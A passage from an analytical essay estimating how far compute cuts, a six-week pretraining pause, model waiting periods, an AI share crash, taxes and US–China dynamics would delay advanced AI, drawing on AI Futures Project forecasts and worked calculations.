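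Those delays are probably too long for late 2026, because Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that AI itself could speed up progress without more chips. Cotra's account suggests that AI is already speeding up research a great deal. The steady trend up to 2025 also can't be used to separate the effect of chips from the effect of hiring more researchers, since both were growing. Whitfill and colleagues checked this and found that halving the growth of computing power while hiring continued would still cut growth in the time horizon by about 45%.

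Larsen and Dean write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. They estimate that the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI, would come about a year later if labs could use no more than 15% of their computing power for capabilities research from January 2027.

That estimate allows a rough check on the worked example. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research computing by about three-quarters. At the growth rates used above, this would delay AI by about 8 months if algorithms keep improving regardless, or 18 months if they slow down equally. The estimated delay of a year is between the two, but this is only mild support for the simpler method because the AI Futures Project's model works differently. The comparison also shows that a one-year delay takes a cut of about three-quarters, even when the cut starts almost immediately.

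### Why a six-week training delay costs only days

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

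Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving algorithms during the six-week pause in pretraining. The pause doesn't reduce the number of chips, so the ones reserved for pretraining can do other work. Anthropic's rivals also haven't stopped. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

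An industry-wide cut in construction, by contrast, would leave less computing power for experiments as well as training, affect every lab at once, and last for years. The Anthropic estimate is therefore a poor guide to what such a cut would do. It is better evidence that labs can rearrange their work when one part of it is briefly delayed.

Lifland finds larger effects from a waiting period, during which a lab can't use a new model for AI research. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates for these proposals, assuming they applied to every model improvement starting in early 2027.

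| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Even with no reduction in the number of chips, the longer waiting period would delay white-collar automation by about as much as a 50% cut in new capacity would if algorithms kept their pace. Lifland cautions that the estimates are very uncertain.

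### Would a crash in AI shares slow progress?

A fall in share prices could reduce expected profits much faster than any tax. People who expect such a fall to slow AI considerably point out that computing power and the number of researchers have both grown because investment has. If investors withdrew, both would grow more slowly, and algorithms would improve more slowly too.

One reply is that companies have already paid for much of the computing power that labs will use over the next year or two, and that hyperscalers could still buy more with income from their other businesses. Better models might then bring investors back before a crash reduced the number of new chips. This argument works if the crash is short. If progress had stalled, investors would have less reason to return, and having less computing power would make a recovery harder.

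A crash could even help the labs that survived it. Owners of data centers built for customers who never arrived would rent them out cheaply rather than leave them empty, so the cloud companies would take the loss while researchers got more computing for each dollar. But labs can cut research spending at short notice if investors demand quick profits. Some of the cheap chips would then go to academics, startups and ordinary businesses, whose work might advance the technology more slowly but might also produce ideas that a lab under commercial pressure would never have tried.

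The length of the crash matters most. If chip sales stopped growing for two years from 2029 and then resumed their old growth rate, the world would have 223 units of computing power at the end of 2030 instead of 676, a delay of 14 months. The delay would keep growing toward two years as the smaller base slowed later growth. A permanent 50% cut that didn't change the growth rate would delay computing power by less than nine months. After the telecom collapse, US companies took about three years to cut their capital spending by half, so a two-year freeze is a plausible bad case.

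Timelines might also change after a crash for reasons that have little to do with funding. If investors sold because new models had disappointed them, progress would already be slowing, and forecasters could easily blame the crash for a delay it hadn't caused. A crash that began with higher interest rates would be much weaker evidence about the technology.

### Would profit-based levers come too late?

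A tax passed in 2027 would probably have little effect on the number of chips before 2029 or 2030, because suppliers have long order books. Some forecasters expect very capable AI before then. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) uses a variant of the AI Futures Project's model to forecast when AI will be able to do nearly all white-collar work. His forecast is June 2027 if AI's judgment about which research matters improves as quickly as its other research skills, and February 2029 if its judgment improves more slowly. He keeps the growth of computing power fixed, which he thinks is reasonable for about two years unless the market crashes. If either date is right, a 10% cut in new capacity from 2029 would delay that milestone by a few days at most.

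Other forecasters expected less, at least until recently. In an August 2025 survey reported by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Someone who thinks advanced AI has an even chance of arriving before 2029 should halve the estimated delays. The 10% cut would then delay advanced AI by roughly 10 to 20 days on average.

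Policies that reduce expected profits could matter more if AI progress is slow. Computing power would probably grow more slowly too, so the same percentage cut would cause a longer delay. A lasting tax would also have years to change what suppliers build. But to delay AI by several months, these policies would have to cut new capacity by something like half, which would require the price sellers expect to fall by at least half. No tax that lawmakers proposed in 2026 would lower it nearly that much.

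Lower expected profits could slow AI more quickly by reducing labs' funding, which investors can withhold within weeks. If a tax made frontier research in particular look unprofitable, labs might lose chips to other users while the world's total stayed the same. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes limiting research computing and taxing deployment according to a model's capability. The tax could reduce revenue from the most advanced models when governments most wanted extra time. But it would slow research less directly than the limits would, because a lab with patient investors could pay the tax or delay release while it kept improving the model.

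Any of these measures would work better if several countries used them. According to Amodei, US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese labs continued at their own pace, a US policy could delay the world's first system at a given level by at most about that long. Chinese labs might slow down too if they learn from American models, but might also speed up with chips that US companies no longer bought. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about the race because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If that ratio held until 2029, and US companies then built half as much as planned while China continued, the ratio would still be above four to one. The United States could therefore probably make a large cut for a time and stay ahead, though a lasting cut would gradually erode its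 lead.
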